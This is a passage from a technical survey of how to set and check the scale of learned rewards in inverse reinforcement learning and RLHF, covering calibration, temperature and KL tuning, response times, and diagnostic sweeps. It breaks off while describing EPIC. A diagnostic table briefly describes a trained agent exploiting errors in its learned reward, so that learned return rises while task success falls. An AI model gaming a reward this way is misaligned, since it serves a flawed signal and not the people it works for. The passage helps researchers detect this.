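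Both studies used hand-written rewards. Orsini and colleagues studied learned rewards, but they tested normalisation only on observations, the inputs of the networks. Normalising observations often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm, and it could help or hurt depending on the environment. Neither fixed statistics from the demonstrations nor running statistics from the agent's data worked better in every environment. They tested only clipping on the rewards, so their study doesn't show whether dividing a discriminator's reward by its standard deviation improves imitation.

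### Scaling in two recent methods

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, infer a reward without repeatedly training a policy. They first fit a generative model to the expert's actions and derive soft Q and V functions from it. They then train a reward network r_θ to predict the target Q(s, a) − γV(s'). Before computing the loss, they clip the target to the range from −k to k and standardise both sides with the running mean m and standard deviation σ of the clipped targets:

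loss = [ (r_θ − m)/(σ + κ) − (clip(target) − m)/(σ + κ) ]²

The two copies of m cancel, which leaves the squared error divided by (σ + κ)². Standardising therefore changes the size of the gradients, but the network still outputs rewards on the scale of the clipped targets, not rewards with a standard deviation of 1.

The clipping limit affects the result. Doubling the temperature assumed for the expert would roughly double the targets, so a limit that had clipped only a few of them might then clip many. Chen and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on the learned rewards in two groups of tasks, and the policies matched or outperformed those from competing methods in most settings. The learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones across six tasks, but correlation does not depend on scale.

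Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, vary the scale on purpose. Their method, DR-IRL, uses demonstrations of safe refusals to train a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harmful request. It then trains the language model with GRPO, whose division by σ removes any difference in scale between the seven reward models. Finally, it multiplies each advantage by a coefficient for the prompt:

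A_i = h × (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The order of operations is important. Multiplying the raw rewards by h would achieve nothing, because h would cancel in the division.

The coefficient h has two factors. The first is sigmoid(d)/sigmoid(d̄), where d is the distance between the model's answer and the demonstrated refusal, based on the similarity of their sentences, and d̄ is the average distance for the category. With d between 0 and 1 and d̄ = 0.5, this factor ranges from 0.80 to 1.17. The second factor is the same for a whole category and depends on how much higher the reward model scores the demonstrations than the model's answers, after removing outliers.

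Cheng and colleagues say that a high value of the first factor indicates an easier prompt, but also that the method concentrates on the hardest cases. The formula gives more weight to prompts when the model's answer is further from the demonstration.

On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, adding the coefficient raised the score from 0.892 to 0.936 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.596 to 0.880 for Qwen-2-7B. Adding it to PPO also raised Llama's score, from 0.690 to 0.772. Qwen's gain of 0.284 is surprisingly large if the coefficients stay close to 1, and the results table gives no error bars. These results suggest that weighting prompts differently can help, but they provide little evidence about the best overall scale.

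### Adjusting the temperature or KL coefficient instead

An algorithm can also leave the reward alone and adjust the term that competes with it. Later versions of soft actor-critic choose α automatically to reach a target entropy H₀. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, give the loss for α as

J(α) = E[−α(log π(a | s) + H₀)]

Its derivative is the policy's average entropy minus H₀, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

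α ← α − η(average entropy − H₀)

The temperature α rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. If someone multiplies the reward by 10, α eventually becomes 10 times larger and the policy is the same as before, although it may behave differently while α adjusts.

The user now has to choose H₀ instead of c. The usual default is minus the number of action dimensions. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, and a value of −1 corresponds to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is a fairly precise policy if actions range from −1 to 1.

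A target entropy also removes differences in the strength of preferences. Suppose the target is 0.325, the entropy of a driver who takes route A 90% of the time. A reward gap of 2.20 then gives α = 1, a gap of 22.0 gives α = 10, and a gap of 0.41, from a driver who takes A 60% of the time, gives α = 0.18. The agent takes A 90% of the time in all three cases.

Zhan and colleagues also criticise automatic tuning because the soft Q values include α times the entropy, so their training targets change whenever α does. They further object that the method uses the same entropy target in every situation. However, the loss constrains only the average entropy over states, so the policy can still be more random in some states than in others. Hafner and colleagues report that fixed entropy targets slow exploration when rewards are rare and reduce final performance when rewards are frequent.

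Zhan and colleagues instead learn separate Q functions for reward and entropy, and set a target for the total discounted entropy of a trajectory. On a simulated humanoid, their method achieved an average return of 12,542, compared with 10,829 for the algorithm they built on. But they multiplied the usual negative target by 20 for the humanoid and one other walking robot, because random actions easily make these robots fall. The new target requires an almost deterministic policy, which may account for part of the gain. The change also shows that a target entropy can need as much tuning as a reward scale.

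For language models, the corresponding method adjusts β to reach a target KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used this rule in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019):

e = clip(KL/KL_target − 1, −0.2, 0.2)

β ← β(1 + 0.1e)

Each update changes β by at most 2%, so a tenfold increase takes at least 117 updates. Ziegler and colleagues' rule controls the policy's total distance from the reference model. It differs from the adaptive penalty in the original PPO paper, which doubles or halves its coefficient to limit how far the policy moves in a single update.

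If rewards under the reference model follow a normal distribution, the formula for drift given earlier implies that β settles at

β = cσ / √(2 × KL_target)

Doubling the reward scale c doubles β and leaves the final policy unchanged. With σ = 1, c = 1 and a target of 8, β settles at 0.25.

The same adjustment removes a useful safeguard, which is that a fixed β keeps the policy close to the reference model when the reward model barely distinguishes between completions. If σ is only 0.1, for example, a fixed β of 0.25 would keep the divergence at 0.08. The adaptive rule lowers β to 0.025 and allows the divergence to reach 8, even if the small differences in score are mostly noise.

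## Calibrating the scale against outside evidence

Standardising a learned reward on balanced data gives the same gap of 2 between routes A and B for a driver who takes A 60% of the time and one who takes it 90% of the time. Calibration uses evidence about the driver to distinguish them. With α = 1, the gaps should be 0.41 and 2.20, so the standardised reward should be multiplied by c = 0.20 for the first driver and c = 1.10 for the second.

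The evidence needed to set the reward scale depends on what the agent will weigh the reward against. Choices and comparisons measure preferences in units of noise, which is enough if the agent should behave like the expert under an entropy bonus of known weight. If the agent has to weigh the reward against a safety penalty or a price, setting the scale requires evidence of preference strength in the same unit as that penalty or price.

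### Held-out behaviour

Suppose an engineer has inferred a reward R whose size is arbitrary, for example because its weights have unit norm. The engineer can choose c as follows:

1. Before fitting R, set aside some demonstrations. Split them by trajectory or by driver, since neighbouring actions in one trajectory are not independent.
2. Fit R to the rest and freeze it.
3. For each of several values of c, solve the soft Bellman equations for cR at the temperature that training will use. The solution is a policy π_c.
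4. Add up log π_c(a | s) over the held-out actions, and keep the c with the highest total.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses a likelihood of this form for demonstrations, but applies it to rewards that are already known. Step 3 needs a new solution for every c because the soft values contain an entropy bonus that does not grow with the reward. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, one solution is enough because the ordinary optimal Q is multiplied by c.

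As an example, take two junctions where each choice ends the episode. R puts the better option ahead by 0.5 at the first junction and by 0.2 at the second. The held-out data contain 40 choices at each, and the driver takes the better option 36 times (90%) at the first and 28 times (70%) at the second. With α = 1:

| c | Predicted share, first junction | Predicted share, second junction | Average log-likelihood per choice |
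|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 55% | −0.59 |
| 2 | 73% | 60% | −0.52 |
| 4.35 | 90% | 70% | −0.47 |
| 10 | 99% | 88% | −0.62 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 98% | −1.11 |

The best value of c is 4.35. At c = 20, the model predicts the driver's choices worse than a coin toss, which would score −0.69. A scale about 2.3 times too large lowers the likelihood nearly three times as much as one 2.2 times too small. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 80 choices, and the 95% interval for c runs from about 2.6 to 6.1.

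The choices used to set c must be ones that were not used to fit R. If the engineer fitted R by maximum likelihood with α = 1 and no regularisation, c = 1 will fit the training data best even when R is overfitted. Suppose the network gives 99% probability to actions the driver takes 90% of the time. Its gap is 4.60 when it should be 2.20, so c should be 0.48, but only held-out choices can show this. The held-out choices must also include some mistakes, or the likelihood will keep rising with c.

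#### When one temperature does not fit

Both junctions in the example imply nearly the same scale, 4.4 and 4.2, but a real driver may be much noisier in some situations than in others. Suppose the second junction is usually congested and the driver takes the better option there only 55% of the time. That junction alone would then imply c = 1.0. The best single value, 3.5, fits neither junction. It predicts rates of 85% and 67%, while the driver's true rates are 90% and 55%.

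The driver may be more distracted in traffic, or may care less there than R implies, and we cannot tell which from the choices. An agent that only has to reproduce the driver's choices at separate junctions can use a different c for each, given enough held-out data. But if the agent has to accept a loss at one junction to gain at the other, the right trade-off depends on which explanation is correct.

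*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) offers a way to model the second explanation. A robot learns how context changes the importance of each feature, such as how much its distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot. A person compares two states and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that it does so equally in both. If the stove is off, being 2 or 10 steps away should count the same. The robot then learns a reward from these adjusted features. With simulated users, the learned reward ranked pairs of states as accurately as the baselines did, using a tenth of the preference queries. In a user study, 12 people taught the robot their own contextual preferences. The method can therefore correct the relative size of rewards in different contexts, but someone still has to set the overall scale.

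### Held-out comparisons

A reward model trained on comparisons predicts that a judge will prefer the first completion with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/α), where the temperature α is normally 1. Calibration fits α to held-out comparisons by minimising the average negative log probability of the judge's choices. Dividing every score by the fitted α (setting c = 1/α) gives a reward that predicts the right frequencies at a temperature of 1.

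Doubling the temperature halves every lead, so the new odds are the square root of the old ones. A predicted agreement of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, falls to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The table applies this correction to a reward model whose scores are twice as large as they should be.

| Lead in score | Predicted agreement, α = 1 | Observed agreement | Predicted agreement, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 69% | 60% | 60% |
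| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% | 90% |

In every row, the model picks the same winner at both temperatures. Its accuracy therefore doesn't measure its scale, and two reward models with identical accuracy can need very different values of c.

The expected calibration error is a common summary of the mismatch. Predictions are grouped into bins, and the error is the average absolute difference between each bin's mean prediction and its observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. If the three rows above have equal numbers of comparisons, the error is 11 percentage points at α = 1 and close to zero at α = 2.

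Many data sets always list the preferred completion in the same position, so every label is the same and the observed frequency in every bin would be 100% (or 0%). *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by adding a flipped copy of each comparison with the opposite label. In the data for *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), the preferred item is always second, and the paper's calibration plots cover only half of the probability range.

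A fitted temperature makes differences between scores meaningful, but as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, a single score still has no meaning because the offset is arbitrary. Deciding whether one completion is safe enough to show a user requires a further calibration step that maps scores to probabilities of being safe.

The result also depends on how a win is defined in the test data. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, excluding a category that allows several correct answers. Each remaining prompt has four responses, one of which is correct. A temperature fitted to these data would relate scores to the chance that a response is correct, which may differ from the chance that an annotator prefers it. The paper plots the ten best-calibrated models from the leaderboard, so its figure doesn't show how well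 calibrated a typical model is.

#### Noise and strength stay mixed

Even a perfectly calibrated comparison model can't be used to determine how much better one completion is than another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows why by deriving the Bradley-Terry formula from random scores, much as economists derive the softmax rule from private shocks. Spreading out the completions' scores has the same effect on the judge's choices as moving their average scores closer together.

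Pooling labellers adds to the problem. If the careful and hurried annotators from earlier, who prefer A 90% and 73% of the time, supply equal numbers of labels, the pooled figure is 81.5%. That gives a reward gap of 1.48, which is calibrated for the pool but not for either group. If an analyst knows who gave each label, they can fit one shared reward and a separate temperature for each person. This works only if the labellers share the same reward and differ only in how noisy their choices are.

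High agreement is a problem even with a single judge. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare fixing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice. Judges would choose the better text almost every time in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

### Tasks with known rewards

If the experimenter knows the reward, the only unknown in the softmax model is the temperature, α. Suppose a driver plays a game in which one route is worth 4 points more than the other, and takes the better one 88% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so α is 4/1.99, or about 2 points. If the same driver later chooses between two real routes, whose rewards are unknown, and takes route A 90% of the time, the log-odds are 2.20 and the reward gap is 2.20 × 2 = 4.4 points. Calibrating α in the game separates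 preference from noise, provided that the driver is as noisy on real roads as in the game.

Ghosal and colleagues tested this procedure in grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. (They write 1/α as β and call it rationality.) A simulated person gave feedback five times on each of four known rewards, and the researchers chose the temperature that made this feedback most likely. They then used that temperature to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The feedback consisted of demonstrations, comparisons or decisions about when to stop the robot. When the person was very noisy, the fitted temperature gave much better results than a default of 1, and almost matched the true temperature.

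As with the junctions, assuming too little noise did more harm than assuming too much. If a person makes a mistake that loses 2 points, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at most e⁻² = 14% at α = 1. At an assumed α of 0.1, the limit is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, so the observer nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains a maximum-likelihood answer at any temperature. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend assuming too much noise rather than too little when there is no good estimate of it.

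That advice concerns inference. Its effect on scale is less benign, because with enough data an inflated temperature also inflates the learned reward relative to any safety cost. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the true reward a robot loses by planning with the inferred reward. Regret depends on which policy the inferred reward ranks highest. Their experiments therefore show that fitting the temperature improves the ranking of policies, but not that it gives the reward the right scale for later training. The improvement is consistent with the theorem that a wrong temperature preserves the ranking, because the theorem assumes unlimited data, while the experiments used five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards.

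Real people also make systematic mistakes. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, who attended mainly to extreme moments, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting the temperature helped with the first two biases but not with optimism. The best temperature for a short-sighted person was similar across rewards. For an optimist it varied, so a value measured on one task would not transfer well to the next.

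In a study by Ghosal and colleagues, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The researchers gave the controls slippery dynamics to make demonstrations difficult. Fitting the temperature improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could then avoid the noisy demonstrations. This partly answers the objection to a single temperature, since fitting a separate value for each kind of feedback is practical and useful. But the study is small, and the researchers concede that it may be hard to make people adopt an experimenter's reward as their own. They suggest fitting the temperature while averaging over unknown rewards, in which case the assumed distribution of rewards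 sets the scale.

### Ratings and willingness to pay

Researchers can ask people how strong their preferences are instead of inferring this from their mistakes. Ratings are the simplest method, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a response rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. The steps on a rating scale need not be equal, and two people may use the same scale differently.

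They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one completion with a better one. If w is the stated amount for moving from completion y to y', the reward model minimises

(r(x, y') − r(x, y) − w)²

A gap of 5 then means an improvement worth five times as much as a gap of 1. Ordinary comparison data would record only one win for each pair, whatever the size of the gap. In this data set, one annotator rated the improvement from a spreadsheet error message to a full answer about data structures at 6.34, while the gap between two acceptable explanations of "nuclear family" was rated 0.13.

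Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone. Suppose model 1 is better on one prompt and model 2 is better on another. Two developers may agree on this but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong choice for one of them.

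Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from two public data sets, and reported that stating an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing. The amounts were more tightly clustered, with thinner tails, than the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say the Bradley-Terry model implies. On held-out data, rewards trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% lower squared error than rewards trained on choices. Some of that difference may come from units, because a reward in log-odds can mispredict a stated amount just because it is on a different scale.

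The training experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model by treating β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. The version for stated amounts makes the difference in this implicit reward match w:

(β log[π(y')/π_ref(y')] − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − w)²

When this loss is zero, training has multiplied the odds of y' over y by exp(w/β). With β = 1, the factor is 567 for the error message and 1.14 for the nuclear family, so the amounts control how far the policy moves.

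In the most direct test, labellers compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which let them judge the models as a whole. Training on stated amounts favoured the model the labellers preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The two methods favoured different models in 48 cases, and training on stated amounts matched the labellers' preference in 92% of those.

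Training a 7-billion-parameter model on the real data produced a more mixed picture:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was no better overall at predicting which option people preferred. It did better on the pairs people cared about and worse on style, as a reward with the right relative sizes should.

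These experiments calibrate the scale of one prompt relative to another, but not the overall scale. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so the results are no longer in units of currency. This makes labellers comparable if they differ only in how freely they name large sums, but it also erases any real difference in how much they care. An engineer who wants to subtract a cost in dollars should keep the amounts in dollars. The amounts were also hypothetical, and people may state more than they would pay.

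#### A price among the features

When the expert's choices involve spending money, the learned reward can be converted to currency. Suppose a driver chooses between toll roads and slower free ones, and maximum-entropy IRL with α = 1 gives weights of −0.5 per euro of toll and −0.1 per minute. Dividing the reward and the temperature by 0.5 puts both in euros. A minute is then worth 0.20 euros, and the temperature is 1/0.5 = 2 euros. A gap of 2.20 in the original reward becomes 4.40 euros, which an engineer can compare directly with fuel or repair costs.

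The noise level cancels in this calculation. A driver with the same preferences but twice the temperature would have weights of −0.25 per euro and −0.05 per minute, and a minute would still be worth 0.20 euros. This answers the objection about careful and hurried people better than any reweighting of their choices, because money is a unit that does not depend on how consistent they are. However, money may still mean more to a poor driver than to a rich one.

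The method requires tolls that vary independently of journey time, a driver who pays them personally, and a precise estimate of the price weight. If the weight is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, a 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the implied temperature could be anywhere from 1.1 to 10 euros.

### Response times

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, turns this into an equation. Evidence for option A accumulates at a rate v, the reward gap, with random noise added. The person chooses A when the total reaches a barrier b, or B when it reaches −b. This gives

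P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv))

average decision time = b tanh(bv)/v

The choice probabilities alone follow a Bradley-Terry model with α = 1/(2b), so a more cautious person, who has a higher barrier b, makes fewer mistakes. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is exactly v/b.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the reward when only choices are available, but much more slowly when response times are available too. The table applies their large-sample formulas to a single pair, with b = 1. The last two columns give the number of comparisons needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

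| Reward gap v | Chooses A | Average time | Comparisons, choices only | Comparisons, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.73 | 280 | 140 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 | 4.1 million | 600 |

Choices at a gap of 3 are almost indistinguishable from choices at a gap of 6, but decisions take half as long at the larger gap. Response times could therefore help determine the scale where an expert almost never errs.

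Sawarni and colleagues' training loss allows for errors in the estimated average time. A simple version would minimise (Y − r·t)², where Y is the choice and t is the estimated average time, but any mistake in t would go straight into the reward r. They instead use

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)²

where T is the observed time and r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward from choices. Small errors in t and r₀ then have no first-order effect on r. In synthetic tests and on image preferences, this loss consistently beat both the simple version and training on choices alone. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the approach to other models of decision-making and notes that many experiments already have time stamps from which response times can be recovered.

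#### Pooling people who disagree

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that one can recover the average preference using response times, even when many anonymous people contribute one choice each.

Suppose three people in ten prefer A by 6 and the other seven prefer B by 1, with b = 1. The average gap is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 in favour of A. But A wins only 38% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A. No amount of choice data would correct this, but response times would, because the people who strongly prefer A answer much faster. Echenique and colleagues give a formula that converts each choice and its response time into an unbiased estimate of that person's gap, so the average of these estimates converges to 1.1.

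The formula requires the barrier b, which they estimate from the fastest responses. How quickly a person can possibly answer depends mostly on how far the evidence has to travel, and little on v. If L(λ) is the average of exp(−λT), then

−log L(λ)/√(2λ)

approaches b as λ grows. At λ = 50, with b = v = 1, this gives 0.89, and their improved version, (log L(λ) − log L(4λ))/√(2λ), gives 1.00. On synthetic data and on a set of real choices between payments at different times, the method matched one that knew the barrier in advance. Estimates from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed error.

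The method assumes that everyone has the same barrier, which Echenique and colleagues equate with a common temperature. Suppose the careful and hurried annotators both have a gap of v = 1, but their barriers are 1.10 and 0.50. From choices alone, the careful group seems to have the stronger preference, since it agrees 90% of the time and the hurried group 73%. If an analyst divides the average choice by the average time and ignores the barriers, the hurried group appears to have the stronger preference, at 2.00 against 0.91. Multiplying each result by that group's barrier gives the correct value of 1 for both, but this requires enough data to estimate a barrier for each group.

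Reading time is another difficulty. If each response time includes an extra 0.1 units for reading, the improved estimate of b in the example rises from 1.00 to 2.50. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for such delays. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the delay affect their own loss only slightly, but they also note that the delay may depend on the text. Reading two long language model completions could easily take longer than choosing between them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people use response times to judge how strongly others feel, for example when bargaining, but cautions that the relationship is complex.

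Even with perfect timing data, the unit of the scale has to be chosen. All these formulas set the noise in the accumulating evidence to 1, but doubling the noise, v and b together would produce the same choices and response times. Response times can therefore distinguish a strong preference from a cautious decision, but not from unusually clear evidence. They are also missing from the standard preference data sets for language models, although Echenique and colleagues argue that recording them would cost almost nothing.

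### Building the scale into preference training

Some methods change the training loss so that the learned reward has a chosen scale, but not all of them base that scale on evidence.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, start from a weakness of DPO. Its loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected completions, so both can fall during training as long as the rejected one falls faster. They add two squared terms:

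(log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − 1/(2β))² + (log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] + 1/(2β))²

where y_w is the preferred completion and y_l the rejected one. The terms pull their rewards, in the original units, towards +1/2 and −1/2.

Xiao and colleagues call a policy calibrated if its implicit reward equals the true reward. When only comparisons are available, however, they assume the values ±1/2 instead of measuring them, which is normalisation in the terms used here. The target gap is then 1 for every pair, whether judges agreed 55% or 99% of the time.

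Even so, the gains were large on some tests. The table compares methods that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and preference data. IPO, an earlier method, fixes only the gap between the two completions.

| Test | Starting model | DPO | IPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 28.1 | 21.8 | 27.1 | 34.9 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 3.2 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 21.7 |
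| MATH, competition mathematics | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

Cal-DPO improved the model's mathematics, whereas DPO made it worse. IPO, which fixes only the reward gap, brought little or no improvement over the starting model. Cal-DPO probably helps mainly by keeping the preferred completion's probability above its starting value, which depends more on the reward's offset than on its scale. GPT-4 preferred Cal-DPO's summaries to the data set's chosen text 59.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for DPO's. For dialogues, the figures were 64.6% and 59.4%.

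Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let the scale vary between pairs. Each pair has its own parameter τ, and the loss is

−τ log σ((r_w − r_l)/τ) + ρτ

with τ between a lower limit τ₀ and an upper limit τ_max. The best gap is τ times the log-odds of the preference. When judges are nearly undecided, τ falls to τ₀, and when they clearly agree, it rises to τ_max. With limits of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, a 60% preference gives a gap of 0.04 and a 90% preference gives 11. The ordinary loss would give 0.41 and 2.20.

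Hong and colleagues stress that τ is not a calibration temperature. A calibration temperature shrinks the scores of uncertain cases to make the predicted probabilities accurate, whereas τ deliberately exaggerates the difference between clear and unclear preferences. The resulting reward no longer predicts how often judges agree.

They trained three simulated robots with PPO, using ten runs per setting and preference labels derived from the true reward:

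| Robot | Return, ordinary loss | Return, adaptive scaling | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 85.6% | 85.5% |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 92.1% | 91.4% |

Returns rose by 6–28% although the reward model's accuracy barely changed, which is more evidence that accuracy doesn't measure something important to policy optimisation. When the researchers selected hyperparameters by accuracy, returns fell under both losses, but adaptive scaling still gave higher returns (1,135 against 745 on Hopper).

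Part of the gain may come from a larger reward overall. On Ant, about 60% of the τ values reached the upper limit, and Hong and colleagues tuned that limit. A comparison with the ordinary reward multiplied by a well-chosen c would show how much the variation between pairs contributes. Their variant without an upper limit still scored 3,117 on Ant. The learned τ also rose with annotators' confidence scores in a summarisation data set, so it tracks strength of preference to some extent.

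*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea to train reward models for role-playing chatbots. It subtracts a margin M from the score difference inside the Bradley-Terry loss. M measures how much more probable the preferred reply is than the rejected one under the reward model's own text generator. If judges prefer a reply 90% of the time, the fitted score gap becomes 2.20 + M. The trained model ranked replies 13% better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, although it was also trained on additional data that it had labelled and filtered itself.

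The margin is computed from the model rather than from human judgements. As written, it sums over the tokens of each reply, so a difference of 0.1 per token over 100 tokens adds 10 to the gap, much more than the 2.20 that came from the judges. Anyone who uses such a reward to optimise a policy with a fixed KL coefficient should first fit a temperature on held-out comparisons, without the margin. A reward trained with adaptive scaling needs the same step, though a single temperature can restore only the reward's average size, not the relative sizes that τ changed.

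## Testing the choice and recognising a wrong scale

When a policy trained on a learned reward behaves badly, the scale may be wrong, the optimiser may be badly tuned, or the reward may rank behaviour wrongly at any scale. Retraining the policy at several values of c helps distinguish these explanations.

### The two-sweep test

1. Freeze the reward, and save its temperature and any normalisation statistics with it.
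2. Switch off anything that rescales rewards or adjusts α or β automatically.
3. Train new policies from scratch with c = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, keeping α or β fixed. Use at least five random seeds for each value.
4. Repeat step 3, but also multiply α or β, and every other term in the objective, by c.
5. Compare the policies on measures that don't depend on c, such as task success, entropy and the return under the original learned reward.

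Step 3 is a reward-only sweep and step 4 is a joint sweep. Joint scaling leaves the best policy unchanged, so any differences in the joint sweep come from the learning process. The sweeps share their runs at c = 1, so with five seeds they take 45 runs in total. If training takes a lot of compute, using three values of c and three seeds reduces the total to 15.

The driver who takes route A 90% of the time provides an example. The reward gap is 2.20 at α = 1. Suppose an agent starts by choosing A half the time and adjusts its log-odds d of choosing A by gradient ascent. With p as the probability of A and a learning rate of 1, each step adds

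p(1 − p)(2.20c − αd)

to d. After 100 steps, the agent takes A this often:

| c | Reward-only sweep, α = 1 | Joint sweep, α = c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 86% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

At c = 10, the joint sweep still gives 90% but the reward-only sweep does not, so scaling the reward alone has changed the objective. At c = 100, the joint sweep also misses 90%, although the best policy still takes A 90% of the time. The first step raised the log-odds to 55, where the gradient is almost zero, and the agent never recovered. At c = 0.01, the joint sweep falls short of 90% because 100 steps are too few to reach it.

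Real results are noisier, but there are four basic patterns:

| Reward-only sweep | Joint sweep | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results change | No change | The reward has a different weight relative to α or β |
| Results change | Results change | The optimiser is sensitive to scale, and the objective may have changed as well |
| No change | No change | Scale doesn't matter in this range, or the program is still adjusting α or β |
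| No change | Results change | The program is still normalising rewards, so only α or β really changed |

The last pattern is typical of GRPO, which cancels any multiplier on the reward but not one on β.

The best policy's learned return, measured in the original units, never falls as c grows. If the trained agent's learned return falls in the reward-only sweep, training has failed to find the best policy, perhaps because the agent stopped exploring. If its learned return rises while task success falls, the agent is probably exploiting errors in the reward.

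### Symptoms and rival explanations

Each of these symptoms can come from a bad scale, but each also has a common cause that has nothing to do with scale.

| Symptom | How scale can cause it | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy stays nearly uniform | The reward is too small for α | The observations leave out what the agent needs to tell good actions from bad | Raise c. If the policy becomes decisive but no more successful, look at the observations |
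| The policy soon settles on one action | The reward is too large for α or the learning rate | That action really is the best one | Force the agent to try other actions and compare their returns |
| The value loss explodes | The loss grows by c² or more | The network learns from its own estimates, and its errors feed back | Divide the loss by the variance of returns. If the result still grows, units are not the problem |
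| Clipping shrinks every gradient | Gradients grow with c | The limit suits a smaller network, with fewer parameters contributing to the norm | Repeat the run at c = 0.1 and see whether clipping continues |
| KL divergence keeps rising | The reward is too large for β | The program evaluates the policy and the reference model with different settings | Measure the divergence before the first update, when it should be zero |

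An agent that ends episodes too early, or avoids ending them, may have a reward with the wrong offset. In *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) address this by learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode and counting it at every later step. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the reward by 99, so an error of 0.1 in it shifts the value of ending the episode by 9.9. Changing the scale c doesn't fix this, because c multiplies the error and the rest of the reward equally.

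### Comparing learned rewards with EPIC and STARC

Judging a reward by training a policy on it is slow and can be misleading. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the policy can perform badly under a good reward because the optimiser failed, and can perform well under a bad one. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

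Comparing the raw values of two reward functions is also an unreliable test. Skalse (2025) notes in *STARC*, a summary of a paper of the same name, that a reward and a positive multiple of it rank policies identically but can be any distance apart. Two rewards with opposite signs can be very close if both are tiny, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

EPIC, the method that Gleave and colleagues propose, removes these differences in three steps:

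1. Remove any shaping by replacing each reward with

   R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

   where S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two new rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions.
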